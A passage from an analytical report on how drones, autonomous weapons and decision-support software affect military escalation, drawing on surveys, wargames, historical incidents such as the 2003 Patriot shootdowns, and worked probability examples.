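where N is the number of incidents in a period and p is the chance that each one escalates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals have 20 incidents a year involving crewed aircraft and that 2 percent escalate. E is then 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, or two escalations every five years. If the rivals switch entirely to drones and have 100 incidents a year, of which 0.5 percent escalate, E is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. Each incident is four times safer, but escalation is 25 percent more common. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one escalation in a year rises from 33 to 39 percent.

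The switch makes no difference when the two products are equal:

N(drone) × p(drone) = N(crewed) × p(crewed)

Rearranging gives the break-even point:

N(drone) ÷ N(crewed) = p(crewed) ÷ p(drone)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.02 ÷ 0.005 = 4, so drones reduce escalation only if they cause fewer than 80 incidents a year.

This assumes that drones replace every crewed flight. If the rivals keep flying crewed missions as before, the drone incidents add to the crewed ones and E is 0.9. Each crewed incident that drones prevent offsets four drone incidents, so drones would have to prevent 25 crewed incidents to offset 100 of their own, and there were only 20 to begin with. The result is better if drones replace something more dangerous. Replacing an air raid that has a 10 percent chance of escalating offsets 20 drone incidents.

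The value of p is also fixed in the formula, but it could rise with N. Governments may tolerate a first or second violation but lose patience at the tenth.

### Sending a drone instead of a pilot

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else, or nobody, bears the consequences. A leader who sends a drone doesn't risk having a pilot killed, or captured and shown on television. Schleusener, in an essay on Lin-Greenberg's book, argues that leaders gain discretion when using force does them less political damage, and gives American counterterrorism drone campaigns as an example. There is less evidence about autonomous weapons. The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation* discusses a warning about moral hazard from an earlier researcher, Panter, but acknowledges that his findings were inconclusive.

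Iran seems to have behaved as the theory predicts. It had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have spied on Pakistan but rarely sent any across the border, according to Lin-Greenberg. After building up its drone fleet in the 2010s, it sent several drones into Pakistani airspace in 2017. Relations were also worsening that year because of militant attacks, so drones may not be the whole explanation.

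Lin-Greenberg thinks the 1960 Paris summit would very likely have continued if the Soviet Union had shot down a drone instead of a piloted U-2, according to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Losing a drone would have been a milder incident, but more incidents might have followed. Eisenhower stopped the overflights after the U-2 was shot down, and he would have had less reason to do so if no pilot had been aboard. In the 1960s the United States kept sending reconnaissance drones over China even after Chinese forces had shot some down.

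Lin-Greenberg asked 78 US military officers whether they would launch a mission to destroy a factory where a rival state was developing chemical weapons. Depending on the version of the scenario, the United States planned to use special forces, a crewed bomber or a drone. In every version, the enemy had a 50 percent chance of attacking the American force, and the mission had a moderate chance of success. Eight percent of officers would have launched the mission with special forces, 31 percent with the bomber and 63 percent with the drone. One major who rejected the bomber mission suggested using a drone or a cruise missile instead.

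When 303 members of the American public answered the same question, the type of force made no clear difference. Between 52 and 61 percent would have launched the mission in each version. Lin-Greenberg then asked 1,609 other Americans whether they approved of such a plan, and this time he varied the chance of success:

| Force used | Approve, low chance of success | Approve, high chance of success |
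|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 20% | 61% |
| Drone | 40% | 77% |

People preferred a drone strike to a ground raid with the same chance of success, but they cared more about whether the mission would succeed. A ground raid that would probably work was more popular than a drone strike that would probably fail. A leader therefore can't rely on public support for a mission just because it is uncrewed.

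Other studies that Lin-Greenberg cites found that US presidents and national security officials preferred drones. But most of this evidence comes from Americans. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a paper on a cross-national experiment, warns that scenarios in earlier studies often used terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval for autonomous weapons.

### Shooting at a drone

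If states retaliate less for lost drones, their opponents also risk less by firing at them and so have more incentive to fire. In 2012 Iran reportedly tried to shoot down an American Predator over the Persian Gulf. Lin-Greenberg says in Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) that the United States protested and began escorting Predators with F-22 fighters, and that Iran had still not tried to shoot down a crewed aircraft. Because of the escorts, using drones put more pilots near Iranian forces.

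After Iran shot down the Global Hawk in June 2019, an Iranian commander said his forces had decided not to fire at an American P-8 patrol plane flying nearby with 35 people aboard. If he was telling the truth, the incident happened only because the Global Hawk had no crew.

Lin-Greenberg's seven wargame teams also played a game about whether to shoot at an intruding aircraft. An attack aircraft from Katunia had entered Dakastan, flown low over military posts and ignored radio calls. In 30 minutes it would reach an air base used by US forces. The aircraft was a crewed Su-25 jet for three teams and a CH-4 drone for the other four.

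The teams facing the jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a defecting pilot or a broken radio. All three planned to send fighters to escort it away. If it had refused to leave, one team would have kept escorting it unless it directly threatened people, and the other two would have fired warning shots.

The teams facing the drone were quicker to assume an attack. One put its air defences on alert and planned to shoot if the drone approached a town or a base. The other three sent fighters first, but none of the four planned warning shots. A fighter pilot on one team pointed out that a drone has no crew aboard to see them.

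All three teams facing the jet worried that shooting would cause escalation, while only one of the four teams facing the drone raised the subject. Yet every team was prepared to shoot in some circumstances. The main difference was how many chances the teams gave the intruder to turn back.

A survey experiment found a wider gap. Officers read about an attack aircraft approaching a coalition base and chose the strongest response they considered appropriate. When the aircraft was a drone, 51 percent chose to shoot it down, compared with 10 percent when it had a pilot. Among the public, the figures were 36 and 9 percent.

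### Combining the experiments

Alnajar complains that Lin-Greenberg never says whether incidents that are "more frequent" but "less escalatory" add up to more or less violence overall. Lin-Greenberg's surveys of officers allow a rough estimate. A drone leads to a reprisal if its owner launches it, the opponent shoots it down and the owner then strikes back. The table gives the officers' answers at each step. Each ratio is the figure for drones divided by the figure for crewed aircraft, and the bottom row is the product of the ratios. For the last step, the crewed figure is for a shootdown that killed the pilot.

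| Decision | Officers, crewed | Officers, drone | Officers' ratio | Public's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the mission | 31% | 63% | 2.05 | 1.10 |
| Shoot down the intruder | 10% | 51% | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Strike back after a loss | 57% | 21% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All three | | | 3.8 | 1.3 |

If governments behaved like these officers, using drones would lead to almost four times as many reprisals. Drones would cause about ten times as many shootdowns (2.05 × 5.00), but officers were only 2.7 times less willing to strike back over a drone. The public's answers imply roughly the same number of reprisals with or without drones.

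The samples are too small for a firm conclusion. A rough 95 percent interval runs from 0.8 to 17 for officers and from 0.6 to 2.6 for the public, so both results are consistent with drones making no difference. The steps in the calculation also come from unrelated scenarios: a raid on a factory, an intruder near a base and the loss of a spy plane. Americans answered for both sides. Still, the calculation shows that milder retaliation is not enough to conclude that drones reduce escalation.

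### Cheaper force and the choice of war

Moral hazard might also affect the decision to start a war. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* is a doctoral dissertation on autonomous weapons from the RAND School of Public Policy, dated August 2023 and published by RAND in July 2026. It uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to model two major powers in a confrontation over a third country.

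The dissertation finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely in three ways: by improving the prospects of success, by lowering the economic costs of war and by increasing the political benefits of fighting. A much simpler model than the dissertation's shows why. Suppose a state attacks if

q × B > C

where q is its chance of winning, B is the value of winning and C is the cost of the war. If q is 0.4, B is 100 and C is 45, the state stays at peace, because 40 is less than 45. It would attack if new weapons raised q to 0.5, raised B to 120 or cut C to 35.

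According to the dissertation, none of these effects is guaranteed, and each would be a marginal incentive for America's competitors. New technology can also help the defender. The dissertation recommends that the United States make its commitment to the third country more credible by improving its own prospects of success and making mobilization cheaper, rather than by making fighting cheaper.

It also reports that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention, and that moral arguments could influence support the most. This counts against the idea that removing soldiers from danger makes intervention more popular everywhere. But there could still be a small effect, and Russia's leaders depend less on public approval than elected leaders do.

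Reducing the losses from war can also make compromise harder. According to Alnajar, Lin-Greenberg concedes in his book that drones shrink the range of settlements that rivals can accept. Suppose two equally strong states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would inflict losses worth 10 on each. Each expects to gain 50 − 10 = 40 by fighting, so both would rather accept any division that gives each side between 40 and 60 than fight. If drones cut each side's losses to 2, the range narrows to between 48 and 52. A settlement is still possible, but a small misjudgement about who would win could now prevent it.

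Surveillance drones may have the opposite effect and prevent some crises from starting. Mahnken, Sharp and Kim proposed a theory of "deterrence by detection" in 2020. As Lin-Greenberg summarizes it, drones can reveal that a rival is mobilizing, which allows the defender to position its forces and discourage an attack.

However, drones often have to fly close to a rival to watch it, which gives the rival more chances to shoot at them. Lin-Greenberg objects that the theory doesn't fully consider how losing these drones might affect escalation. Detection also doesn't always deter. The US government publicly warned about Russia's build-up around Ukraine for months, but Russia still invaded in February 2022.

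### Russian drones over NATO territory

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and NATO jets shot down at least three. Poland requested consultations with its allies, and NATO strengthened its air patrols in the east. One of the defenders' missiles reportedly hit a Polish house, though nobody was hurt.

When three MiG-31s entered Estonian airspace ten days later, NATO pilots intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, as MIT SHASS points out. This difference matches the survey results, but the two cases were not equally dangerous. Fighters can escort a jet back across the border, whereas an attack drone may explode wherever it comes down.

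The incursions continued in 2026:

- On 12 August NATO ambassadors discussed violations in Poland and Romania and held Russia fully responsible (Dumitrescu (2026), in *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace*). Eight days later, Euronews' *NATO jets scrambled as drone enters Romanian airspace* (2026) reported another case.
- On 20 November two Russian missiles and a suspected drone came down in Poland. The prime minister called this a likely provocation, timed to coincide with European military exercises there (PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026)). The defence minister also accused Moscow of provocation (The Moscow Times' *Poland Condemns Russian 'Provocation' After 3 Airspace Violations* (2026)).
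- On 23 November a drone entered Poland during another wave of strikes on Ukraine (ABC News' *Russian drone flies into Poland during overnight strikes on Ukraine, Warsaw says* (2026)). The military authorized a shootdown but held fire as the drone turned east (Vivdych (2026), in *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*).

NATO did not strike Russia after any of these incidents. Poland's military said it held fire on 23 November to avoid endangering civilians, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian drone breaches Polish airspace during attack on Ukraine* (2026). Its restraint therefore had little to do with the lack of a crew.

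Russia has mostly used drones alongside heavier weapons rather than in place of them. It was not sending crewed bombers across Poland before it had long-range drones, and it still fires missiles at western Ukraine. Moral hazard may explain some of the drone incursions into NATO airspace, if Moscow is using drones to test NATO because it has no pilots to lose. Others may be accidents caused by jamming or faulty navigation. The number of accidents would depend on how many drones Russia launches at targets near the border, regardless of how much risk it is willing to take with NATO.

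The incursions may also have changed the risk that each new one poses, because NATO pilots reportedly have more authority to fire than they had in 2025.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan became the first nuclear-armed states to use drones against each other on a large scale. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The fighting began with crewed jets and missiles on 7 May, when India struck nine sites that it described as militant camps. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian jets. India later acknowledged losing aircraft but didn't say how many.

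On 8 May India attacked Pakistani air defences with loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before diving at a target. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places that night. On 10 May each side fired missiles at the other's air bases, and India hit one near the headquarters of Pakistan's army. The two governments agreed a ceasefire the same day.

Drones may have replaced heavier force for part of this time. After the air battle on 7 May, they gave both governments a way to hit back without risking more pilots. But without drones, the fighting might have stopped sooner, as it did in 2019 after each side carried out one round of air strikes. India's attacks on air defences may also have helped its missiles get through on 10 May.

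The sequence fits the second explanation slightly better, since heavier force came both before and after the drones. It doesn't prove that drones prolonged the fighting, because the killings in April had already put India's government under strong pressure to act.

In four days, India and Pakistan went from strikes on suspected militant camps to missile attacks on each other's air bases. Someone who counted each drone as an incident would still record hundreds of incidents and no war, because far fewer than 1,000 people died.

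## Can autonomous weapons start or widen a clash that no one ordered?

Weapons in automatic mode have attacked aircraft that nobody meant to attack, so a machine can start a clash without an order. No opponent's machine is publicly confirmed to have then fired back on its own. Few weapons in use in 2026 seem to be set up to do that, and a war would still need people to keep giving orders after the first exchange.

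### The feared sequence, step by step

Suppose two rival fleets are shadowing each other during a crisis, with armed drones overhead. A sensor picks up a flash of sunlight, and software classifies it as a missile launch. A drone attacks the supposed launcher. The other fleet's weapons return fire automatically, and the two sides exchange several salvos before any officer understands what is happening. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer warned of chains of events like this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They are usually called "flash wars", as in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*.

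Each step depends on how the weapons work and on what their owners allow them to do:

| Step | What must be true for the sequence to continue |
|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Rival forces are within range of each other's sensors |
| Wrong classification | Nobody with better information checks the software's label in time |
| Attack | The weapon is armed and in an automatic mode that covers this kind of target |
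| Automatic reply | The other side has a weapon that attacks the shooter without an order |
| Late human notice | The exchange outruns the people who could stop it, and neither side runs out of weapons |

Rival forces come within range of each other all the time, and their systems will inevitably misclassify some targets. A mistaken attack is less likely, because a commander must first have switched on the automatic mode, and in peacetime few probably would. An automatic reply is the least likely step, because most automatic weapons are defensive. Shooting down a missile doesn't harm whoever launched it, so the exchange ends there.

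A clash that no one ordered requires several events in a row, so its expected frequency depends on the probability of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals' sensors produce 1,000 ambiguous readings a year and software misreads 1 percent of them as attacks. If a weapon is free to fire in 10 percent of those cases, and 5 percent of the resulting attacks trigger an automatic reply, the expected number of exchanges is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years.

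But the last two percentages would probably rise together in a crisis, when both sides have reason to switch on automatic modes. If they rose to 80 and 50 percent, the rate would be four exchanges a year, which gives a 14 percent chance of at least one in a two-week crisis. A long peacetime record without an exchange would therefore be poor evidence of how likely one is in a crisis.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

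The best-documented cases of a wrong classification ending in an attack come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March an American Patriot battery, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal had apparently failed.

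On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, but the launchers were in automatic mode and fired once ready.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) blames the Patriot shootdowns on false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Scharre writes that in the F/A-18 case, people had also lost track of what they had allowed the launchers to do.

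The error rate looks tiny as a share of coalition flights but alarming as a share of Patriot engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 or so. But the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so about two in eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

The day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot got a warning that a radar had locked on to his jet. He fired a missile at the radar, which turned out to belong to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a reply, and the shot was fired by a person who had seconds to act on what a machine had done. All three incidents involved allies, so they can't show how an enemy would have responded.

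The US Navy's investigation of the 1988 *Vincennes* case found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while members of the crew reported it as descending. The Forge treats the case as another machine error, but the Navy's finding makes that doubtful.

### What runs without a person in 2026

Automatic defences have been in combat use for decades. Most of the newer systems automate only part of an attack:

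| Function | Combat use by 2026 | Who or what selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down incoming missiles, shells and drones | Routine | Software, in a mode that a person has switched on |
| Following and hitting a target after lock-on | Yes, in Ukraine | A person |
| Searching an area and attacking whatever fits a description | Reported, but hard to confirm | Software |
| Assessing intelligence and planning strikes | Yes, in Iran | A person, with advice from software |
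| Counterattacking whoever fired, without an order | No public confirmation | Software |

The best-known report of a drone hunting people on its own comes from Libya. A United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 had pursued retreating fighters there the year before, and that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had chosen and hit anyone on its own. Such cases are hard to confirm because a drone's wreckage looks the same whether a person or software aimed it.

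Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites news reports that US forces in Iran used Anthropic's language model Claude for intelligence assessments and strike planning, which are forms of decision support. In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon set out broader plans to use AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". China is building prototypes that can identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space, according to a Georgetown University analysis of thousands of its military's procurement requests. Procurement requests for prototypes show intent but don't establish that the weapons are in service.

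Automatic counterattack would not need much new technology. Artillery units already have radars that calculate within seconds where a shell came from, and a person then orders the return fire. Automating that order requires little more than permission, so a government could do it quickly and without its rivals noticing.

### Errors that look like orders

Unlike soldiers, who each make different mistakes, copies of the same software share the same flaws. Scharre argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a whole fleet of weapons could therefore fail in the same way at once. An opponent attacked in six places within a minute would find it hard to believe that nobody had ordered the attacks.

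A third party may also cause the error deliberately. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, discusses "catalytic escalation", in which a third party sets two rivals against each other. In his example, an outsider disguises a cyberattack on a state's nuclear command system, and the state mistakes it for the start of a rival's first strike. An armed group that wanted its enemies to fight each other might get the same effect in a smaller clash by feeding false signals to an autonomous weapon's sensors.

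Autonomous software can act dangerously without malfunctioning if it follows its programming in a situation its programmers didn't foresee. Horowitz and Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), gave the example of an order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A naval captain can interpret that order, but they argued that no AI system of the time could.

That part of the argument is dated, because large language models can now interpret such an order, though nobody knows how reliably they would do so in a crisis. But the relevant software is aboard the weapon, and it usually has to run on a small computer without a connection to a data centre. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, for instance, keeps its models in the cloud, which the company says prevents anyone from building them directly into weapons.

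### Speed

Speed can be dangerous even if every machine works perfectly. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz examined how autonomous weapons speed up operations and reduce human control over choices in battle. A state that expects to lose within minutes if its rival shoots first has a reason to shoot first itself, or to let its machines fire without waiting for permission. Either choice leaves less time to find out whether a warning is false. Johnson argues that once shooting starts, faster action and reaction give leaders fewer chances to offer a way out, and fighting can spread to new places as well as intensify.

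Autonomous weapons can also make a clash harder to stop. Some are built to keep working when an enemy jams their communications, but jamming also prevents their owners from recalling them. Horowitz and Scharre point out that fighting could continue after leaders had agreed a ceasefire. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, which British and American troops fought because news of a peace treaty had not reached them. A modern equivalent might be an underwater drone that sinks a ship two days into a truce. A timer that disarms the drone would limit this danger but make the weapon less useful.

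People can escalate quickly without autonomous weapons. The February 2018 fighting in which Israel lost an F-16 began when an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. So far as anyone knows, people chose every step after the drone's entry, although The Forge presents the case as an example of automated systems driving escalation.

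### Machines that set each other off

Two opposing systems can also produce a result that neither would produce alone. Altmann and Sauer stress that rivals can't test their weapons together beforehand, so nobody can know how two hostile drone swarms would react to each other.

In a harmless example from 2011, two Amazon sellers used software to price a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, and the other at about 1.2706 times. Both programs worked as intended, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.2706 = 1.268 with each round of updates. At that rate, a $50 book would cost more than $20 million after 55 rounds. The textbook's actual price reached $23.7 million.

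The same arithmetic applies to weapons. Let R be the average number of further automatic attacks that each attack sets off. After n rounds, the total number of attacks is

1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ

Suppose a round takes ten seconds and people need five minutes to stop the fighting, so n is 30. If R is 0.5, the exchange dies out after about two attacks, however slow the people are. If R is 1.2 and nobody runs out of weapons, there are about 1,400 attacks, and stopping the exchange in half the time reduces the number to 87. Speed matters most when R is above 1. A defence that fires only at incoming missiles keeps R at zero, so what a weapon is allowed to fire at matters more than how fast it fires.

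The usual comparison is with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. An investment firm's program was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace tied to trading volume. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the firm's program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and recovered most of that within about half an hour. As in the bookselling case, this could happen without any program malfunctioning.

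The comparison fails most seriously when it comes to recovery. When prices were near their lowest, the exchange automatically halted trading in the futures contract for five seconds, and buyers returned. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No comparable authority can halt two hostile navies at once or undo the sinking of a ship. Falling prices also attract buyers, who push prices back up, but sinking enemy ships doesn't necessarily make anyone less willing to shoot.

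In other respects, the comparison with trading programs overstates how easily a war could start. Trading programs are built to deal with one another thousands of times a second, while opposing weapons seldom meet. A missile takes seconds or minutes to reach its target, a ship takes hours to move into range, and a launcher soon runs out of ammunition. These limits don't prevent an exchange of fire, but they make it more likely to end before it spreads.

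### RAND's wargame

The best-known simulation of such a crisis is a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong, who led the project, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems, and the players could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons.

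The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. According to Wong, the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". People died as the crisis grew, and Wong said it was "a different game after that". Her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. Her account fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that players respond more strongly when a shootdown kills someone, and it suggests that a clash between machines becomes much more dangerous once it kills a person.

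Some players changed their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve, an example of what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance." In practice, a rival may miss the signal or suspect a bluff because, as Horowitz notes, outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a weapon is.

The game is weak evidence about how likely machine-speed escalation is. It was an exploratory exercise, and no comparison group played the same crisis with only crewed forces, so we can't tell how much of the escalation came from autonomy. The machines were also imaginary. The people who designed and ran the game decided how fast they were and how they behaved, and different assumptions could have produced a calmer result. RAND drew a modest conclusion, that militaries should assess how escalatory new systems might be before using them in a crisis.

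### Will militaries hold back?

Horowitz gives the main reason for optimism, which is that militaries want weapons that work, and a weapon that attacks the wrong target does not. Commanders also dislike giving up control over when fighting starts. If leaders think AI is dangerous, they may use it more cautiously, which would reduce the risk. As evidence, he says the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to its adoption by the US military. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* likewise describes technological, organisational and budgetary barriers to new military technology, but also warns of "over-eager adoption".

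However, Horowitz was writing mainly about nuclear weapons, where one mistake could be catastrophic. A navy may accept far more risk with a cheap drone boat. He also expects restraint to vary between states. Those confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike can be cautious, while more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. Authoritarian leaders may also prefer machines to soldiers they don't trust.

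He thinks the danger is greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough about a technology to deploy it but engineers haven't yet solved its safety problems. Events in 2026 suggest that the United States may be close to that point with some systems. The Pentagon's January memo called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the use of AI. In the dispute that followed, Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons until the models were reliable enough not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers, and the Pentagon banned the company from military contracts, according to Hiebert.

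Rivalry can weaken caution too. Horowitz himself warned with Scharre in 2021 that militaries might cut testing short because they expected their rivals to do the same. They said this pressure is strongest just before and during wars, and gave the early use of poison gas in the First World War as a possible example. A military that shows restraint in peacetime may therefore not do so in a crisis.

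### Would an opponent believe it was a malfunction?

An autonomous weapon might make it easier for both sides to back down. A government that blames faulty software doesn't have to admit to an attack or punish a popular commander, and its opponent can accept the explanation without looking weak.

Something like this happened in March 2022, when an Indian cruise missile flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without hurting anyone. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not grant, but Pakistan did not retaliate. India's own inquiry later blamed officers for not following procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them. India's first explanation helped prevent retaliation even though it was at best incomplete. But the missile was unarmed and alone, and the two countries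 were not in a crisis. Pakistan would have had much less reason to accept the same explanation on the night of 8 May 2025, when hundreds of drones were in the air.

Disbelief doesn't always lead to escalation either. Iran's leaders rejected the American claim that the *Vincennes* had shot down the airliner by mistake. According to The Forge, Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. Yet about two weeks later Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision, because Iran's leaders took it as a sign that the United States was about to join the war against Iran.

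Autonomous weapons make it harder for a government to convince the other side that it didn't order an attack. Horowitz and Scharre argue that when such a weapon fires, the other side can't tell whether any person intended it. The same doubt can arise about troops, but investigators can question a soldier, and witnesses can describe his orders. A weapon's computer log is easy to edit, and even an honest government has a reason to keep an authentic log secret, because it may reveal how the weapon works.

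Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what a claim of malfunction is worth. Let p be the opponent's initial estimate that an attack was an accident. If a is the chance that a government would claim a malfunction after a real accident, and d is the chance that it would do so after a deliberate attack, the new estimate is

p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × d]

Suppose an attack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate, and that 90 percent of governments would claim an accident if it were true, while 60 percent of deliberate attackers would claim one falsely. The claim then raises the estimated probability of an accident only from 50 to 60 percent. Now suppose the government also grounds every weapon of that type and hands over its data within a day. Perhaps half of honest governments would do that in a crisis, but only 5 percent of deliberate attackers,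 who would be giving up weapons they were about to use. The estimate then rises to 91 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an explanation is convincing if a liar would have to give up something important to offer it.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a wargame for 107 national security experts in which an autonomous weapon, set to fire automatically, kills Chinese personnel by accident. The accident is part of the scenario, so the game provides no evidence of how likely such accidents are.

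### Agreements on autonomous incidents

In a 2021 paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which was followed by fewer dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. They suggested rules for how autonomous vehicles should behave near other forces, markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is, and areas that autonomous vehicles would have to avoid. Officers from the two sides could also ask each other about a new vehicle before it caused an incident.

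Rules like these would make accidents rarer and honest explanations easier to believe. If a government had promised to report every malfunction and share certain data, staying silent after an incident would look suspicious. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. He also sees a difficulty with sharing information, because it could expose a weapon's capabilities or help a rival build better ones. Markings have a weakness too, since a government can paint the same symbol on a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one.

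Few people had worked on the idea in detail. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one workshop participant thought the workshop had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed and autonomous systems than anyone had before.

CNAS and the Hoover Institution later ran a tabletop game about uncrewed systems in the South China Sea. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that participants concluded the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused to join, or joined and then broke them. Unilateral rules can reduce collisions and accidental shots by one side's own machines. They do less to make China believe the other side's explanation of an incident, because China would have no agreed way to check it. CNAS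 (2024) notes that a two-party deal may be easier to reach, but rules among like-minded states can influence countries outside the group. At the third international summit on responsible military AI, held in Spain, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the declaration. The United States, China, Russia and Israel were among those that refused.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called them "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while China's State Council called them "AI incidents". Neither announcement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel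 may cover military accidents, such as a drone boat firing by mistake, or only accidents with civilian AI.

A communication channel lets a government explain itself quickly, which matters if the other side is deciding within hours whether to strike back. But claiming a malfunction over the channel doesn't prove there was one. The channel also helps only if someone uses it. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in March 2022, yet Pakistan complained that India had not told it about the missile immediately. To make an explanation credible, the United States and China would have to agree beforehand on what evidence they would hand over, how soon, and which weapons they would ground in the meantime.

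## Do people escalate more when a machine advises them?

There is no good evidence that people escalate more when a machine advises them. In the few experiments with military personnel, people often distrusted advice from software, but hardly any of these experiments measured escalation. Distrust can prevent an attack when the software gives a false warning, but it can also lead a crew to shoot down an airliner that the software identified correctly.

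### Where the advice enters

When an unknown aircraft approaches a warship, people have to work out what it is, what it intends, how they could respond, and how the other side would react. Decision-support software can help with each question, and the effect of an error depends on which question it concerns.

| Question | What software can supply | A possible error | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
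| What is it? | A label, such as "fighter" | It labels an airliner as a fighter | An attack on people who posed no threat |
| What does it intend? | The chance that it will attack | It rates a routine patrol as an attack, or the reverse | Early fire, or a ship caught unprepared |
| What can we do? | A ranked list of responses | It leaves out waiting or protesting | A stronger response than leaders would otherwise choose |
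| How will they reply? | A forecast of the rival's reaction | It misses a threshold that matters to the rival | Inadvertent escalation |

Nobody can check a forecast of the rival's reply until after acting on it, whereas a second radar or a radio call can expose a wrong label within minutes. There are also few past crises from which software could learn to forecast. CSIS expects a program trained on the historical record to underestimate the chance of war because wars are so rare. For nuclear warning the record is almost empty, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that developers would therefore have to train the software on simulated attacks. Its errors would then depend partly on what the developers imagined.

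Experiments mostly cover the first question because it has a right answer.

### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was correct.

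People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The description of the adviser also mattered. When participants read that the adviser had been tested extensively, they changed their answers most often for a human, but when they read that it was still being tested, they changed them more often for an AI.

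Changing an answer isn't always automation bias, though, since the advice may be right. Participants identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly on average, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take the advice. The falling end of the curve may also be based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

### Cadets, soldiers and officers

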